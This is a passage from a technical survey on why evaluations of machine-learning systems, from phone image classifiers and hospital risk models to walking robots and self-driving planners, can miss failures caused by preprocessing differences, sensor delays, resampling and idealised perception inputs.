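The differences described so far come from software that works as intended. App developers also make mistakes, because they often have to rewrite the training code's image preparation for a phone without full documentation. For *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) collected typical errors from engineers who ship such apps and introduced them into Android image classifiers one at a time.

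A different resizing method changed accuracy by 1 to 3 points, much as in *SysNoise*. Swapping the red and blue channels lowered accuracy by 7 to 19 points. Scaling pixel values to between 0 and 1 when the network expected −1 to 1 lowered it by up to 20 points, and rotating the picture by 90 degrees lowered it by 21 to 39. None of these errors stops the program. With the wrong scale, the network in effect receives a washed-out picture and still recognises many objects, so a developer may conclude that the model is not very good.

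The effect depends heavily on the task. In object detectors, wrong channels or scaling lowered scores by at most 4 points, and the resizing method changed them by only 0.1. Wrong scaling badly degraded speech recognition, while segmentation and text classification were less affected.

A laboratory test that reuses the training code would miss all of these errors, because it measures how the app would behave if it were written correctly. Qiu and colleagues therefore run the app's own data through a reference pipeline and compare the two stage by stage. In some apps, the comparison found the fault outside the preprocessing. Certain compressed networks scored 0% because of a faulty operation inside the network software.

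### The same patients from two databases

A similar mismatch occurs in medical models that don't use images. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a model at the University of Michigan's hospital that estimates each patient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection. They had developed it on records from a research database that receives data a day to a week late, so for live use they needed a second pipeline, which gathers medications, vital signs and locations within eight hours.

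The model scored 0.778 on the research database for 2019–20 and 0.767 in live use the following year. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random infected patient above a random uninfected one. Patients and hospital routines had also changed between the two years, partly because of COVID-19. To separate the effect of those changes from that of the live data pipeline, Ötles and colleagues waited until the research database included the patients from the live period, then extracted their data from it. The model scored 0.783 on this data, so the changes over time had raised the score by 0.005 and the live pipeline had lowered it by 0.016.

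With only 188 infections among 26,864 hospital stays, these differences are well within what chance could produce. The paper also reports the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from what happened (lower is better). It rose from 0.163 to 0.186 with the passage of time and then to 0.189 with the live pipeline, so by that measure nearly all the deterioration came from time. The method for separating the two causes is more convincing than either result.

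The inputs differed much more than the scores. Of the model's 8,070 input features, 77% differed between the pipelines for at least one patient on one day, and 20% differed in more than 1% of cases. The two pipelines' risk estimates had a correlation of 0.9. In 46 hospital stays the estimates were at least 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of those stays included many days when the live pipeline had failed to run. Replacing the live medication histories with the research versions raised the score from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the study, which suggests that repairing the live medication histories would help most.

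### Are newer models less sensitive?

Larger models seem to be less affected. In *SysNoise*, the combined drop fell from 4.4 points for the smallest EfficientNet to 2.3 for the largest, and most other families showed a similar trend. Results were mixed for the newer vision transformers, a design that many current systems use to read images. One family, Swin, lost at most 0.3 points from a change of decoder but about 1 point from colour conversion, while the older networks lost at most 0.3 from colour conversion.

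Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, still respond to changes that people barely notice. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) tested such models on pictures with markers drawn on them and found that varying only the JPEG quality changed the ranking of models with similar scores. Some developers compress images deliberately to weaken attacks. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) padded and resized images for ten vision-language models in ways that left the content essentially intact. How often correct answers stayed the same didn't depend consistently on the original image size, but for seven of the models, wrong answers were more likely to change when the original image was small.

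None of this repeats the library comparisons of *SysNoise* on current models, so it can't show whether the effect of those differences has grown or shrunk. One clear change is that much of the preprocessing now happens inside a commercial service. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) measured the effect of that preprocessing for seven models from four vendors. Recent Claude models receive images of at most 2,576 pixels on the long side, so a car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000-by-6,000-pixel drone photograph is only about 6 pixels wide when it reaches the model. Gemini converts every image to a limited number of tokens, the units that the model processes. OpenAI's default setting keeps images at full size but rejects very large ones.

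Vohra and Xu tested how small the models could read by showing them random five-character codes printed at ten sizes on plain backgrounds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read letters 4.2 pixels tall half the time on a background 1,024 pixels wide, but needed 12.0 pixels on one 8,000 pixels wide. To check whether image shrinking caused the difference, they imitated an older Claude limit that keeps 1.74 times fewer pixels per side. If shrinking were the full explanation, letters would need to be 1.74 times taller to stay equally readable. The measured ratios for the two Claude models were 1.73 and 1.78 on the largest background, but only about 1.55 for both on the next largest.

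They also asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. Cutting each photograph into tiles before sending it raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. For Claude, tiles added about 17 points on photographs that would otherwise be shrunk, but also 5.3 and 12.2 points on photographs it receives at full size, so avoiding the shrinking explains only part of the gain. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, mostly because tiles avoid the rejections.

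A tester who uses small images, or crops them to the relevant part, bypasses these limits without realising it. The model may then read every warning sign in the test but miss the same signs in a customer's full-size photographs. Text inputs have a similar problem because the chat template can differ between a test and the product.

Measurements of how small preprocessing differences affect output are hard to find for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, explain that most of these models reuse an image encoder that others trained on web images, and that developers usually leave it unchanged or adjust it only lightly. The models probably inherit the encoder's sensitivity to preprocessing differences, but this would need to be tested.

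### Rare and small objects

Most of the effects above change average accuracy by a point or two, but an average can hide a few dangerous cases, as with the reflective surfaces in the last section. Suppose 1% of a test set shows a distant pedestrian only a few pixels tall. A new resizing method cuts the detection rate for these pedestrians from 90% to 40% and changes nothing else. Overall accuracy falls by 1% of 50 points, or 0.5 points, which is less than the median effect of changing the JPEG decoder in *SysNoise*. If the new method also improved results on the other images by 0.6 points, overall accuracy would rise, and a developer who looked only at the average would adopt it.

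The number of affected cases is also small. A test set of 1,000 images would contain about ten of these pedestrians, and the detector would find four instead of nine. Counting them separately would reveal an alarming drop, but few benchmarks label objects by size. Of the three that Vohra and Xu used, only one marks the location of the object in question.

In the hospital study, the 46 stays with very different risk estimates were less than 0.2% of the total. Infections were rare too, at 0.7%, so even a handful of infected patients among the 46 would have been a noticeable share of those the model was supposed to find.

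An agent could limit the harm if the model reported when it couldn't see something. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got wrong when given the whole photograph but right when given tiles of it, where the service had most likely lost the detail. The Claude models gave a confident wrong answer in 5 to 9% of these cases and the Gemini models in 43 to 48%. An agent that requests a closer look only when the model is unsure would get no warning of these confident errors.

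## What do filtering, resampling and delay do to an agent that acts continuously?

Unlike the classifiers in the last section, a robot or a car acts in a closed loop, many times a second, so the timing of its inputs matters as well as their accuracy. A distance measurement accurate to the millimetre can still lead to a collision if it is a tenth of a second old.

### How much delay a filter adds

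Suppose a car measures the distance to an obstacle 50 times a second and smooths each reading by averaging it with the previous eight. The nine readings range from current to 160 milliseconds old, so their average age is 80 milliseconds. If the car approaches at constant speed, the filtered distance equals the true distance 80 milliseconds earlier. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 1.6 metres in that time, so the obstacle is 1.6 metres closer than the filtered distance. In general, a moving average of $N$ readings taken $T$ seconds apart adds a delay of $(N-1)T/2$ seconds.

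A tester who works from recordings can smooth the readings without this delay by averaging each one with the four before it and the four after it. A live system can't do this because the later readings don't exist yet.

Simulators can remove delay too. Liotet's *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of Atari games, where the simulator, unlike the physical world, can pause while the agent computes its next move. Delay also arises after the policy has chosen an action. Bao and colleagues explain that a motor's electrical behaviour smooths torque commands much as a filter smooths readings, so the torque arrives late and with lower peaks. They warn that policies trained in simulators without this effect are often too aggressive or badly timed, and become unstable on hardware.

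### A stable loop that becomes unstable

Suppose a controller corrects a deviation $x$ in proportion to its size, but has only the value from $\tau$ seconds ago:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

Here $k$ is the strength of the correction, per second. If there is no delay, the deviation shrinks to zero for any positive $k$. A delay of $\tau$ seconds makes the controller keep correcting after the deviation has gone, so it overshoots and has to correct in the other direction. These overshoots shrink to zero if $k\tau$ is below $\pi/2$ (about 1.57) and grow if it is above.

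At the limit, an oscillation neither grows nor shrinks. If $x = \cos \omega t$, the left side of the equation is $-\omega \sin \omega t$ and the right side is $-k\cos(\omega t - \omega\tau)$. The shortest delay that makes the two sides equal at all times has $\omega\tau = \pi/2$ and $k = \omega$, so $k\tau = \pi/2$.

A small robot might need a fast loop, such as one with $k = 15$ per second, to keep its balance. In a test with a total delay of 60 milliseconds, $k\tau = 0.9$, so the loop is stable and its swings halve about every tenth of a second. A tester who raised $k$ to find the safety margin would reach about 26 before the loop became unstable, so 15 appears to leave a comfortable margin.

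The production pipeline adds the nine-sample average. The total delay is now 140 milliseconds and $k\tau = 2.1$, which is over the limit. But that limit assumes a pure delay, and an average also shrinks oscillations, which weakens the correction and makes the loop more stable. At frequency $\omega$ it multiplies their size by

$$G(\omega) = \frac{\sin(9\omega T/2)}{9\sin(\omega T/2)}$$

With a delay of 140 milliseconds, the critical oscillation has $\omega = \pi/(2 \times 0.14) = 11.2$ radians per second, or about 1.8 swings per second. There, $G$ is 0.84, so the effective strength of the correction is $15 \times 0.84 = 12.6$. That is still more than the 11.2 at which the swings stop shrinking. The loop is unstable even allowing for the attenuation, and the deviation doubles about every second and a half. (Holding each command until the next reading adds about 10 milliseconds more, which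 changes neither verdict.)

Comparing the two pipelines on recordings from the successful test might give no warning. Once the loop has settled, the deviation is close to zero, and so is the average of nine such values. The difference appears only when something disturbs the robot. The bound based on $\varepsilon$ doesn't help either, because the filter changes nearly every command slightly.

### A fast vibration that looks like a slow sway

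Resampling changes the number of readings per second. Suppose a robot's body vibrates at 12 cycles per second (12 Hz) and its policy receives 10 readings per second. Between consecutive readings, the vibration completes 1.2 cycles. A whole cycle returns the body to the same position, so the readings are the same as those from a 2 Hz vibration, which completes only 0.2 cycles between readings. Because of this effect, called aliasing, the policy may try to correct a slow sway that doesn't exist and so rock the robot.

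No later stage can repair the error, because the readings are identical in both cases. Ten readings per second can represent only frequencies below 5 Hz, so the pipeline has to remove faster vibrations before it resamples. On readings taken 50 times a second, the nine-sample average reduces a 12 Hz vibration to 8% of its size.

The filter that makes a fast control loop unstable can protect a slower policy from a false sway. But if the simulated motors don't vibrate, the filter appears to only add delay, and a developer might remove it from the product.

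### Old, missing and wrongly scaled readings

When a sensor misses a reading, the software may repeat the last one or substitute a default. Repeating the last reading adds delay. If the car's distance sensor repeats the same value for ten readings, that value is 200 milliseconds old by the end, and the car has travelled 4 metres. Substituting a default causes a sudden jump. If a robot's knee is bent by 0.5 radians and one reading drops to zero, software that derives speed from successive positions will calculate that the knee moved at 25 radians per second and then back just as fast.

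A scaling error that only reduces an image classifier's accuracy can make a controller fail completely. Normalisation usually subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both calculated from the training data. If the production software loads an old file in which the standard deviation is half what it should be, every deviation from the mean reaches the policy at twice its proper size. In the control example, this doubles $k$ to 30, so $k\tau$ is 1.8 and the loop is unstable even with no filter and only 60 milliseconds of delay.

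A filter's initial values also affect its output. If the moving average's memory starts filled with zeros and the robot is moving at 9 metres per second, the filter outputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, reaching the correct speed only at the ninth reading. Tests that begin with the robot standing still won't reveal this error, because zero is then the correct speed, but it appears when the software restarts while the robot is moving. Filling the memory with the first reading avoids it.

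### Patient records in four-hour steps

Medical software resamples data at much longer intervals. Researchers who use hospital records to learn treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to convert readings taken at irregular times into regular steps, often several hours long. The policy then recommends doses once per step. Step length can change both what the policy learns and how well it appears to perform.

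Suppose a patient's hourly readings of mean blood pressure are 75, 55, 60 and 80 mmHg, and a doctor gives a drug to raise it after the second reading. In hourly data, the drug follows a dangerously low 55, but in four-hour data the patient's average is 67.5, above the usual target of 65. A policy trained on the four-hour data could learn that doctors give this drug to patients who don't seem to need it. The average also includes two readings taken after the drug, so it reflects part of the drug's effect. A live system doesn't have those readings when the doctor has to decide. ByteDance had the same problem with records that arrived late.

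Changing the step length can also change a policy's estimated value, even when the patients and treatments are the same. Many methods discount a reward for each step before it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, survival at the end of a 72-hour stay keeps 83% of its value over 18 four-hour steps but only 49% over 72 hourly steps. Using a factor closer to 1 for the shorter steps easily corrects this.

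Methods that weight logged data, like Tangri and Calliess's, are harder to correct because the weights multiply across steps. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the doctors to choose each recorded treatment, a stay gets a weight of 5.6 when it is split into 18 steps and about 960 when it is split into 72. Data from a few patients may then determine the whole estimate. A higher estimated value at one step length is therefore weak evidence that the policy would be safer for patients.

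### Training with the disturbances

A policy can learn to cope with some disturbances if it is trained with them. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) measured how well this worked for two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. The simulated tasks were to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and to make a simple two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Each algorithm trained for 30,000 episodes on each task, with five random seeds.

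Separate experiments delayed observations or actions by up to 20 steps, added random noise, froze sensor values, or dropped them to zero for up to 50 steps at a time. Scores fell as delays grew, and late observations did about as much harm as late actions. Frozen and dropped sensors both reduced the final scores considerably. At low failure rates, frozen sensors did less harm than dropped ones, probably because an old value is usually closer to the true value than zero is.

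The next experiments combined the disturbances. In the easy version, observations and actions arrived three steps late, rewards arrived ten steps late, and each sensor value had a 1% chance of freezing for one step and a 1% chance of dropping out. This version also had mild noise, some variation in the robot's body, and ten extra inputs containing only random numbers. Each disturbance alone had left performance close to the best possible. The table gives D4PG's mean scores, out of a maximum of 1,000.

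| Disturbances | Cart and pole | Two-legged | Four-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

DMPO did worse in the easy version on every task. Its humanoid scored only 1, while the four-legged robot, the most stable of the bodies, lost the least. A developer who tests an agent with one production stage at a time could therefore see it pass every test and still fail when all the stages run together.

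These scores don't isolate the effect of preprocessing, because the combined benchmark also varies the robots' bodies and delays the rewards the agents learn from. It also omits the suite's safety constraints, so the scores measure task performance but not how often the agents broke those constraints.

Better training can't recover all of the performance lost to delay. Liotet proves that, for constant delays, a longer delay lowers the best result any policy can achieve, because the agent doesn't yet have some information about the present.

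### Delays that vary

Real delays are rarely constant. A common solution is to hold every action until the longest expected delay has passed, which makes the time it takes effect predictable but also makes every action as late as the slowest one.

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) proposes an alternative for robots controlled over a network. The agent sends a table of possible actions, with one row for each delay the message might have. A small program on the robot checks how late the message is and picks the matching row. The robot carries out the first action in that row and keeps the rest as backups in case the next message is also late. To choose the actions for each row, the agent has to guess which of its earlier actions the robot will have carried out by the time the message arrives, and it assumes that those actions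 had the same delay as the row it is planning.

Wikman and colleagues recorded 100,000 delays on the WiFi network of a university library and replayed them in a simulator. The table compares their method, ACDA, with an ordinary algorithm that treats each observation as current (SAC) and with the best of the other methods they tested on each robot. All the agents trained with the delays.

| Simulated robot | SAC | Best other method | ACDA |
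|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 168 | 2,423 | 4,381 |
| Humanoid | 955 | 2,867 | 5,606 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,325 | 4,159 | 8,369 |
| Hopper | 616 | 2,825 | 3,203 |
| Walker2d | 514 | 2,696 | 4,425 |

Each figure is the best average the agent reached at any point in training, so all of them somewhat overstate performance. ACDA's advantage is less clear when the competing methods can assume a shorter maximum delay. When results under all the tested assumptions are counted, ACDA was best in 15 of 25 combinations of robot and delay pattern.

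For a tester, the pattern of delays matters as well as the average. The library's delays came in runs, so one slow message was often followed by another. ACDA relies on this, and its guesses are less accurate when the delay changes suddenly. The methods that assume a maximum delay improved on some robots but did worse or behaved unexpectedly on others when Wikman and colleagues set the maximum at a level that the delays occasionally exceeded. A test whose delays never exceed the assumed maximum can't reveal this.

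### Meeting the disturbance for the first time

All the scores above come from agents that trained with the disturbance, so we can't use them to predict how a policy trained on clean, immediate inputs would behave when it first met delay in production. It would probably do worse, because it never learned to compensate. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did test policies trained without any disturbances, but they changed the robots' bodies and surroundings, such as pole length or ground friction, rather than the sensors. In many cases the policy failed completely. For sensing, the nearest evidence is Liu and colleagues' experiment with the wrong lidar scan pattern, which did most of its harm on hardware.

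The direction of a test's error can also depend on whether the policy trained with the filter. Suppose a car's policy trained with the nine-sample average and learned that, at 20 metres per second, every obstacle is 1.6 metres closer than the input indicates. If a tester removes the filter, the policy still makes that correction and brakes 1.6 metres too early, so the car looks more cautious than it is in traffic. If the policy trained without the filter, the same test misses the car's late reaction in production. Evaluators therefore need to know which pipeline was used in training, as well as those used in the test and in production.

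### Perfect states during training

Developers of walking robots have found ways to use a simulator's exact values for the body's position and speed in training without needing them in deployment.

A policy can be designed without inputs that a separate state estimator would have to supply. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) uses a policy for a four-legged Unitree Go2 that receives joint positions and speeds, the body's rotation speed and tilt, the command and the policy's own last action. The true forward and sideways speed of the body goes only to the critic, a second network that evaluates the policy's actions and is used only in training. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a related development in which the policy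 estimates the state implicitly, which largely removes the need for a separate estimator. A simulated test of such a policy has one fewer stage to skip. But according to Bao and colleagues, even policies that go directly from sensors to motors typically keep some light state estimation and safety filters.

Other developers first give the policy the true values, such as the friction of the ground, and then train an extra module to estimate them from recent sensor readings. In deployment, the robot uses the module's estimates. A test that supplies the true values bypasses the module, much as Liu and colleagues' complete height maps bypassed the mapping software.

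Removing the estimated inputs doesn't remove the gap between simulation and the real robot. Dao and Fern trained the Go2 to walk on its hind legs, and in simulation it hardly drifted. When they told the real robot to walk sideways at 0.5 metres per second for four seconds, it ended up 1.2 metres too far forward in one of the two sideways directions. The policy had no estimate of its position or forward speed, so the cause was probably the motors, ground contact or timing.

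### Randomising the pipeline

In domain randomisation, the simulator randomly changes conditions such as floor friction or body mass for each training run. Developers can randomise preprocessing too, by varying delays, filter lengths, dropouts and start-up values. The policy then has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range.

The training range has to cover the production pipeline's effects. If a developer randomises the total delay between 40 and 80 milliseconds and production later adds the nine-sample average, raising a 60-millisecond delay to 140, the policy will not have trained on a delay that long. But Dao and Fern note that wider ranges lengthen training and can make the robot overly cautious. In Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' experiments, wider variation in the robots' bodies slowed learning on all four tasks.

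Randomising over even a wide range covers only the kinds of error the developer thought of. Dao and Fern attached a simulated spring to one knee and tried to imitate its effect by adjusting joint friction and armature (the motor's inertia). The policy they retrained this way was much worse than the original. No setting of friction and armature behaves like a spring, so randomising them wouldn't have produced one either. Similarly, a developer who randomises the length of a constant delay never trains the policy on a delay that changes from step to step.

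Domain randomisation usually optimises average performance over all the random draws, so a policy can do well overall and still fall whenever a long delay coincides with a dropped sensor. Robust methods optimise worst-case performance instead, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that these methods tend to be overly conservative.

### Matching the simulator to real data

Developers can adjust the simulator until it resembles their own robot, instead of preparing the policy for many possible robots. The traditional method gives the real and simulated robots the same commands and compares their movements step by step. This is difficult for walking robots, because a tiny difference in the first step soon leads to a very different position.

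Dao and Fern compare real and simulated readings, ignoring the order of the readings. They collect 64 four-second runs and look at the joint positions, joint speeds and policy actions. For each joint, they sort the real values and the simulated values from lowest to highest and compare the two lists pair by pair. They measure the gap as the total difference, averaged over the joints. They then use a search algorithm to adjust the simulator to minimize this gap, and retrain the policy in the adjusted simulator.

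They tested the method with a second simulator in place of the real robot, so that they knew the correct parameter values. They added noise to the motors and shifted the recordings by 20 to 100 milliseconds. At the highest noise level, the method's estimates of six joint parameters were wrong by 19% on average, compared with 86% for estimates from a step-by-step comparison of the same data. On the real Go2 walking on its hind legs, the forward error during sideways walking fell from 1.2 to 0.2 metres. But when the robot turned in one direction, it ended up further from its starting point than before, although the turn was more accurate.

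Ignoring the order of the readings makes the method tolerant of badly synchronised recordings, but it also makes some pipeline faults hard to find. The readings 1, 2, 3, 2 and a delayed version, 2, 1, 2, 3, are identical once sorted. A delay in the policy's inputs shows up only if it changes how the robot moves, and the search may then imitate that change by adding a correction to the motor torque. The simulated robot would walk like the real one even though the simulation lacks the delay, and might stop matching it at a different speed or on a different floor. Measuring the delay directly would avoid this.

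The method is weakest at reproducing failures, which is where a safety test most needs it. Dao and Fern also tried it on Digit, a humanoid that could walk backwards in simulation but fell every time on hardware, so they had no recordings of successful backward walking to match. Falls are so chaotic that two falls can produce very different readings, and the search can match them by making the simulated robot fall in some arbitrary way. The adjusted simulator didn't reproduce the real robot's backward falls, and the policies retrained in it still failed.

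## Can a driving planner be judged on perfect object positions?

A simulator records the exact position of every object, so developers can give a self-driving car's planner the true list of nearby objects. This skips the sensors and the perception software, which normally extracts the list from camera, lidar and radar data.

Suppose a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van. With true positions, the planner receives the cyclist's position even while the van blocks the view. With a perception error model, a small program deletes or moves the cyclist about as often as the real perception software would miss or misplace one. With synthetic sensor data, the simulator draws the scene as the car's cameras and lidar would record it, and the real perception software has to find the cyclist. With recorded data, the software works on real images from a car that met such a cyclist, but the recording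 doesn't change with the planner's actions. If the planner brakes where the original driver didn't, the next image still shows the view from the original car's path.

Developers use nuPlan, Waymax, CARLA and NAVSIM, which give planners different kinds of input. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025), a paper on training driving planners, lists nuPlan and Waymax among the benchmarks that assume perfect perception, and warns that these test only the upper limit of what such systems can do. CARLA, which simulates virtual towns, includes cameras and lidar that differ noticeably from real ones. NAVSIM gives planners recorded sensor data.

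### Which collisions does a perfect list miss?

In *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020), Wong, Zhang and colleagues at Uber's self-driving division measured how much the choice matters. They had 6,500 recorded traffic scenarios from North American cities, with lidar data and labels for the true position of every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. This let them run a planner on the real perception software's output from the lidar data, run it again on a simulated version of that output, and compare the two plans.

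The researchers counted a collision if the planned path would hit something within the next three seconds. They compared the results with the planner's behaviour on recorded scenes using real perception output, not with crashes on the road. On a validation set, the perception software found 94% of vehicles but only 78% of pedestrians and 62% of cyclists, whereas a planner given true positions receives all of them.

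Their simplest error model shifts every object by random Gaussian noise and deletes objects at the real software's average rate. The best is a neural network that receives a map of the scene, including the areas hidden from the car, and learns to imitate the real software's output, with its phantom objects. The researchers tested two planners, one that learned from human driving and a cruise control that follows the car ahead.

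The table shows the share of reference collisions that each simulation also found. It also shows the overlap, which is the number of collisions found by both methods divided by the number found by either. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Planner and input | Collisions found | Overlap | False alarms per 100 reference collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, true positions | 58.2% | 52.9% | 10 |
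| Learned planner, Gaussian noise | 92.7% | 34.5% | 169 |
| Learned planner, learned error model | 74.3% | 65.1% | 14 |
| Cruise control, true positions | 32.4% | 52.9% | (impossible) |
| Cruise control, Gaussian noise | 96.7% | 36.5% | 165 |
| Cruise control, learned error model | 74.1% | 61.3% | 21 |

The share of reference collisions found is not enough to judge a test, because a test that reported a collision in every scene would find 100%. Gaussian noise comes close to this. For every 100 reference collisions, it finds 93 and adds about 169 that don't happen with real perception. An engineer would waste most of their time on these false alarms, and might make the planner needlessly cautious to get rid of them. The overlap penalises false alarms and misses together, so we need both it and the share found to work out how many of each a test produces.

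The published results for the cruise control can't be right, because they give the share of collisions found as 32.4% and the overlap as 52.9%. The overlap can't exceed the share found. Both measures divide the number of collisions found by both methods by a total, and the total used for the overlap is at least as large as the other. On the validation set, the same comparison gave 53.3% found and an overlap of 52.3%, so the 32.4% may be a misprint, and perfect positions may do less badly for this planner than that figure suggests.

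The figures for the learned planner are consistent. The test with true positions reported about 68 collisions, and 58 of them also happened with real perception, so a failure in such a test is good evidence of a real problem. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the test missed 42 of every 100 collisions that happened with real perception. If 30 scenes in 1,000 led to a collision, the test would clear 12 or 13 of them. The false clearance risk would be only 1.3%, but mainly because collisions are rare.

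The ten false alarms also show that the planner can do worse with perfect perception in some scenes. It collides when given the true object list but avoids the collision when given the faulty one, perhaps because a phantom object makes it slow down.

Anyone looking only at average differences would have had little warning. After three seconds, the learned planner's path with true positions was on average only 9.5 centimetres from its path with real perception output. The learned error model reduced this gap to 5.6 centimetres.

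The software that Wong and colleagues simulated also predicts where each object will go, and their perfect version gave the planner the objects' true future movements. The missed collisions in their published examples result from wrong predictions, not wrong positions. A tester who supplied true positions but kept the real prediction software would probably miss fewer collisions than these results suggest.

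The learned error model also worked on 500 recordings of staged hazards from a test track. Tests using the model found 90.4% of the learned planner's collisions, compared with 72.8% for tests using true positions. The model was less accurate for rarer road users. After training on 1,250 scenarios, the paths it predicted for cyclists were on average no closer to the real software's predicted paths than the cyclists' true paths were, and after training on all 2,500 they were only slightly closer.

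### A pedestrian in the wrong place

Wong and colleagues judged each plan without having the car carry it out. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) put an error model in a closed loop. They played recorded sensor data from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, to the perception module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They compared the module's output with the labelled objects to fit separate error models for a front camera, for lidar, and for camera, lidar and radar combined. Apollo then drove a simulated car using an object list from one of these models.

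In the first scenario, a pedestrian steps into the road in front of the car. In the second, the car comes up behind a slower vehicle. The third combines the two. Piazzoni and colleagues ran each scenario 500 times with each error model, and 250 times with error-free perception as a baseline. They treat coming within one metre of an obstacle as seriously as a collision.

| Runs in which the car came within 1 m | Camera | Lidar | Combined |
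|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper has no table of the baseline results, but the runs with lidar show that Apollo's planner can handle all three scenarios when the object list is good enough. So the camera-only car would probably have passed a test with perfect object positions too.

The near-certain failure with the pedestrian happened because the camera model put the pedestrian so far from their true position that the planner didn't recognise the danger. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two did, so an evaluator who compared only detection rates would have seen little difference between the sensors. Adding the slower vehicle made the scenario safer, because the car drove more slowly when there were two potential obstacles.

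We can't conclude from the 99.2% that a real car with this camera would hit nearly every jaywalker. Piazzoni and colleagues matched each reported object to a real one up to 10 metres away, and the size of the position errors depends on that limit. With a stricter limit, some large position errors would have counted as a missed pedestrian plus a phantom one, and their model can't produce phantoms. The model also draws a new position error at every step, so the pedestrian may jump around more than in the output of real software. The comparison between sensors is more convincing than the 99.2%.

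### Twenty missed images in a row

A detector that misses an object in one image usually receives another image of it a fraction of a second later. The danger comes from long gaps in detection, and an average detection rate doesn't measure how long those gaps last.

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of an automatic braking system that takes 20 images a second, where the car crashes only if the system misses an obstacle for a full second. If the detector misses the obstacle in 1% of images and the misses are independent, the probability of 20 misses in a row is $0.01^{20}$, or 1 in $10^{40}$.

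Now suppose the detector still misses 1% of images, but that after one miss it has a 90% chance of missing the next, because whatever hid the obstacle is still there. The probability of 20 misses in a row is then

$$0.01 \times 0.9^{19} \approx 0.00135$$

or about 1 in 740. A test that deletes objects independently in each image, at the correct average rate, would in effect never produce this crash.

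Piazzoni and colleagues model such gaps with a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. At each step, each object is either detected or missed. A detected object stays detected with one probability, and a missed object is detected again with another, $a_{01}$. The average gap lasts $1/a_{01}$ steps, which is 10 steps in the example above and about one step when misses are independent.

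The same gap can be harmless when an object is far away and fatal when it is close. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore divide the area around the car into rings 10 metres wide and sectors of 30 degrees, and distinguish four levels of visibility. Their model gives each combination its own probabilities, using data from neighbouring combinations where there is little data. When a pedestrian walks out from behind a van, the model switches to the probabilities for a more visible object.

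The chain still simplifies real gaps. In the chain, an object missing for three seconds is as likely to reappear at the next step as one that has just vanished, whereas a real detector that can't recognise an unusual vehicle may miss it until the car is very close. The nuScenes labels also come only twice a second, so the fitted model probably can't reproduce gaps shorter than half a second.

### Do the images have to look real?

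Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that "photorealism may be unnecessary" because the planner works from the object list. A simulation therefore only needs to make the same mistakes in that list as the real perception software would make in the same situations.

In principle, an error model can replace the real perception software in safety tests. If it produces every possible object list with the same probability as the real software would, given the same history, the planner behaves the same with both and every safety result carries over. That history includes earlier errors as well as the state of the world, so two detectors that both miss 1% of images don't match if one has longer runs of consecutive misses.

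The practical case for error models is also strong. According to Innes and Ramamoorthy, generating and processing images makes a simulation take about ten times as much computation. Wong and colleagues say a test engineer can sketch a scene of boxes on a map within minutes, while a sensor simulator needs a detailed virtual world and consistent camera, lidar, radar and ultrasonic data. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes how Five, a British company that tested cars in London, used error models as a compromise because its engineers considered full sensor simulation hard to run at the necessary scale and perfect object lists too simple to capture the real world.

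Simulations that take little compute make it possible to study rare failures. Innes and Ramamoorthy built an error model of a real obstacle detector from 37,498 labelled obstacles, and simulated a car that follows another at 70 kilometres an hour until the lead car brakes hard. The following car never crashed in 10,000 ordinary runs. They then trained a program to make the detector fail when failure was most dangerous, and weighted each crash by how likely its errors were under the original model. Now 52 of 100 runs ended in a crash, and the weighted estimate of the crash probability was 5 in $10^{15}$.

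That figure depends on the error model being right about very long runs of misses. The model describes each obstacle with 14 variables, including its position, its type and how much of it is hidden. Given those variables, it treats each image as independent of the others. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the model omits weather, time of day and reflections, which also affect detection, and these conditions last for many images in a row. In the example of the 20 missed images, such persistence raised the probability by 37 orders of magnitude, so an estimate of 5 in $10^{15}$ is not good evidence about a real car on a wet evening.

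Validating an error model is difficult for the same reason. Piazzoni and colleagues say that a model is valid only if the car behaves as it would with the real perception software, and that properly checking a model fitted to real data requires physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier, but they consider it less effective. Engineers at Five avoided the problem by modelling a lidar detector that ran inside the CARLA simulator, where they could compare the two directly. The car behaved similarly with both, but this shows only that the model matches the detector on simulated lidar data.

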